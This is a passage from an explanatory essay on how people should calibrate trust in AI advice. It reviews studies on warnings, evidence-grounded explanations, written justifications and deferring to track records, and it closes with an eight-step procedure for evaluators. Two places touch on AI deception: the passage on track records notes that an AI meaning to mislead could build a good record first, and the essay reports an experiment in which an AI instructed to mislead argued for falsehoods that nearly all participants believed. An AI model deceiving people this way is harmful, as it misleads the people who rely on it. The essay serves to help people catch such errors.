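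Specific warnings may do better. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) varied what 418 people in Britain learned before rating an AI's assessments of 15 skin lesions. Only one version reliably affected how well people's ratings of individual cases were calibrated. It showed that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could change the AI's assessment of the same lesion. Calibration did not improve with practice over the 15 cases. The mix of cases people saw mattered considerably more than what they had learned beforehand.

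### Explanations tied to evidence

Gor and colleagues report that teams in the quiz tournaments abandoned wrong answers 12% more often when an explanation pointed to specific clues in the question. In one round, one AI agreed with a team's answer at 95% confidence, and the other gave a different answer at 80%. The team read both explanations, preferred the second because it cited the text of the question, and switched to that answer, which was correct.

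The researchers measured 57 features of explanations. The best predictors of a right answer included coherent reasoning and a sound understanding of the question. The best predictors of teams' choices were more superficial, such as quotations and overlap with the question's wording. Grounding in evidence was the only feature near the top of both lists. However, the researchers did not assign the explanations at random, and AIs may cite clues more often on questions they can easily answer.

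Overall, the teams' first answers were right 42.8% of the time and a randomly chosen AI teammate was right 59.4% of the time, but the teams' final answers were right 81.7% of the time. That is better than they could have done by copying either AI. The freelancers who researched GPT-4's answers online would have done at least as well by copying them. But the teams were experts, and the question writers had deliberately mixed questions that are hard for AI with questions that are hard for people. The teams also found out after each question whether they had been right, and over the rounds they got much better at choosing between the AIs when the two disagreed.

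### Having to write down a reason

The clearest improvement came from making people justify their decisions. In Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026), *Think Before You Accept*, students in a data science course wrote a short research proposal and received eight suggestions from GPT-4.1 for improving it. Four were sound, and four had deliberate flaws, such as a made-up theory with fictitious references or an irrelevant data source. The comparison covers 129 students. Half were randomly assigned to accept or reject each suggestion, and the other half also had to write a brief reason each time.

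| | Sound suggestions accepted | Flawed suggestions accepted | Sensitivity (d′) | Criterion (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision only | 81% | 65% | 0.49 | −0.63 |
| Decision and written reason | 86% | 41% | 1.31 | −0.43 |

The last two columns are calculated from the acceptance rates using the formulas above. Writing a reason made students slightly less willing to accept suggestions in general, but its main effect was to make them much better at telling good suggestions from bad ones. False trust, the share of accepted suggestions that were flawed, fell from about 45% to 32%.

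Many of the reasons were shallow. Students accepted flawed suggestions with comments such as "worth adding," and one defended the made-up theory by saying that extra evidence is "always nice." Having to write reasons may have helped partly by slowing students down. Among students who didn't accept everything, those who had to write reasons typically took about five minutes and the others about two. The students also knew their own proposals well, so they could often see that a suggestion didn't fit, whereas a patient reading about a trial has less to compare it with.

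### When to defer to a good record

People are sometimes more accurate when they accept all of an AI's answers than when they judge each one themselves. Suppose an AI answers 95 of 100 two-choice questions correctly, and a woman overrides it on 10 of them. She improves on the AI's score only if more than half of her overrides correct mistakes. Since the AI made only five mistakes, she can at best match its score, and only by finding all five.

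In practice, people often override AI answers poorly. When participants in the study by Steyvers and colleagues changed a model's answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions. *AI gives us access to plenty of advice* (2026), from the University of Milano-Bicocca, describes two experiments in which 89 people received advice from seven artificial advisers. People gave too much weight to their own judgment, even when they knew how good the adviser was, and this hurt them most with the best advisers. They seemed to accept that the adviser was better than they were in general, but not in the case at hand.

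That finding seems to conflict with the experiments in which people trusted AI too much. The form of the advice may explain some of the difference. In the experiment by Jones and colleagues with confidently correct answers, the AI persuaded people 42% of the time in conversation, but only 17% of the time when it just stated its answer. People may rely too little on a reliable source that gives no arguments and too much on an unreliable one that argues well. Their initial confidence also matters. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people adopted the AI's answer 81.8% of the time when they were least confident in their own and 35.9% when they were most confident. Deferring only when unsure is a good strategy as long as one's confidence reflects one's knowledge.

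The case for deferring to an AI depends on how long its record is. If it has answered n questions without a mistake, error rates of up to about 3/n are reasonably compatible with that record. This comes from solving (1 − e)ⁿ = 0.05 for the error rate e. A hundred right answers in a row are compatible with an error rate of 3%, and it takes about 3,000 to bring that down to 0.1%. Participants in Jones and colleagues' experiments saw only four right answers in a row, which is compatible with an error rate of more than 50%.

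Even a long track record is evidence only about similar questions. An AI that is right on 99% of 1,000 questions could be wrong on the ten that matter most. This might happen by accident, because important questions are often unusual. It could also be deliberate, since an AI that meant to mislead people on a few questions would do best to answer the rest correctly. Its record would look the same as that of an honest system that makes a few mistakes.

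In Jones and colleagues' first experiment, an AI that had been right four times then argued for a falsehood with 24 of the participants, and 96% of them believed the falsehood. Participants who dealt with an AI that was always wrong noticed that it made many mistakes but couldn't tell why. They thought the AI was about as likely to be misinformed as to have been instructed to mislead them. It had in fact been instructed to mislead them.

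A person can defer to an AI and still check some of its answers, for example a random 5%. If 1% of answers are wrong, she would find a mistake only about once in 2,000 answers. Random checks are therefore good for estimating the overall error rate but poor at stopping rare errors. To catch those, she has to check every answer where a mistake would be serious, even if the system has an excellent record.

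Deferring to an AI is reasonable when it has a long record on the same kind of question, based on verified outcomes, and when a mistake would do little harm or could be reversed. If accepting a false answer would do serious harm, a good record is a reason to take the answer seriously, but the answer still needs checking. The objection that deference leaves no check is strongest when everyone defers, because then nobody verifies the outcomes that a trustworthy record depends on.

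### A procedure for evaluators

Nobody has tested the following steps as a whole, and the evidence for some is much better than for others.

1. Write down your own answer and how sure you are before reading the AI's, and allow yourself "I don't know." The quiz teams worked in this order, and Ventura and colleagues cite research in which it made people less likely to rely on AI advice too much. It may also preserve the doubt that nearly vanished when Marcoccia and colleagues made AI advice available.
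2. Decide what you would lose by accepting a false answer and by rejecting a true one, and work out the threshold L ÷ (L + G). Doing this first keeps a persuasive argument from influencing how much certainty you require.
3. Start from the AI's verified record on this kind of question, if it has one. Use its stated confidence to decide which answers to check first, as the results of Khaitan and colleagues suggest, and not as a probability.
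4. Raise your estimate only slightly because the argument convinced you. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, being convinced by an AI justified moving from 50% to somewhere between 48% and 60%.
5. Find the specific evidence the answer depends on and check it at its source. Choose a check that would probably fail if the answer were wrong and whose result could change your decision. For the woman with the painful knee, that means finding out which patients the sham-surgery trial excluded. This step has support from the quiz tournaments and from the experiment in which people who opened linked sources did better, but in both cases the people who looked harder may have been more careful to begin with.
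6. Write a sentence saying why you accept or reject the answer, and name the evidence. The randomized experiment by Tao and colleagues supports this step. A reason that would fit any answer, such as "worth adding," is a sign that you haven't evaluated this one.
7. Compare your estimate with the threshold. If it falls short and no affordable check could close the gap, reject the answer or leave the question open.
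8. Record how it turned out, whenever you can find out. The people in Jones and colleagues' experiments learned whom to trust only when they received this information. For a decision such as knee surgery, which a patient makes once, hospitals and researchers will have to keep the record for her.
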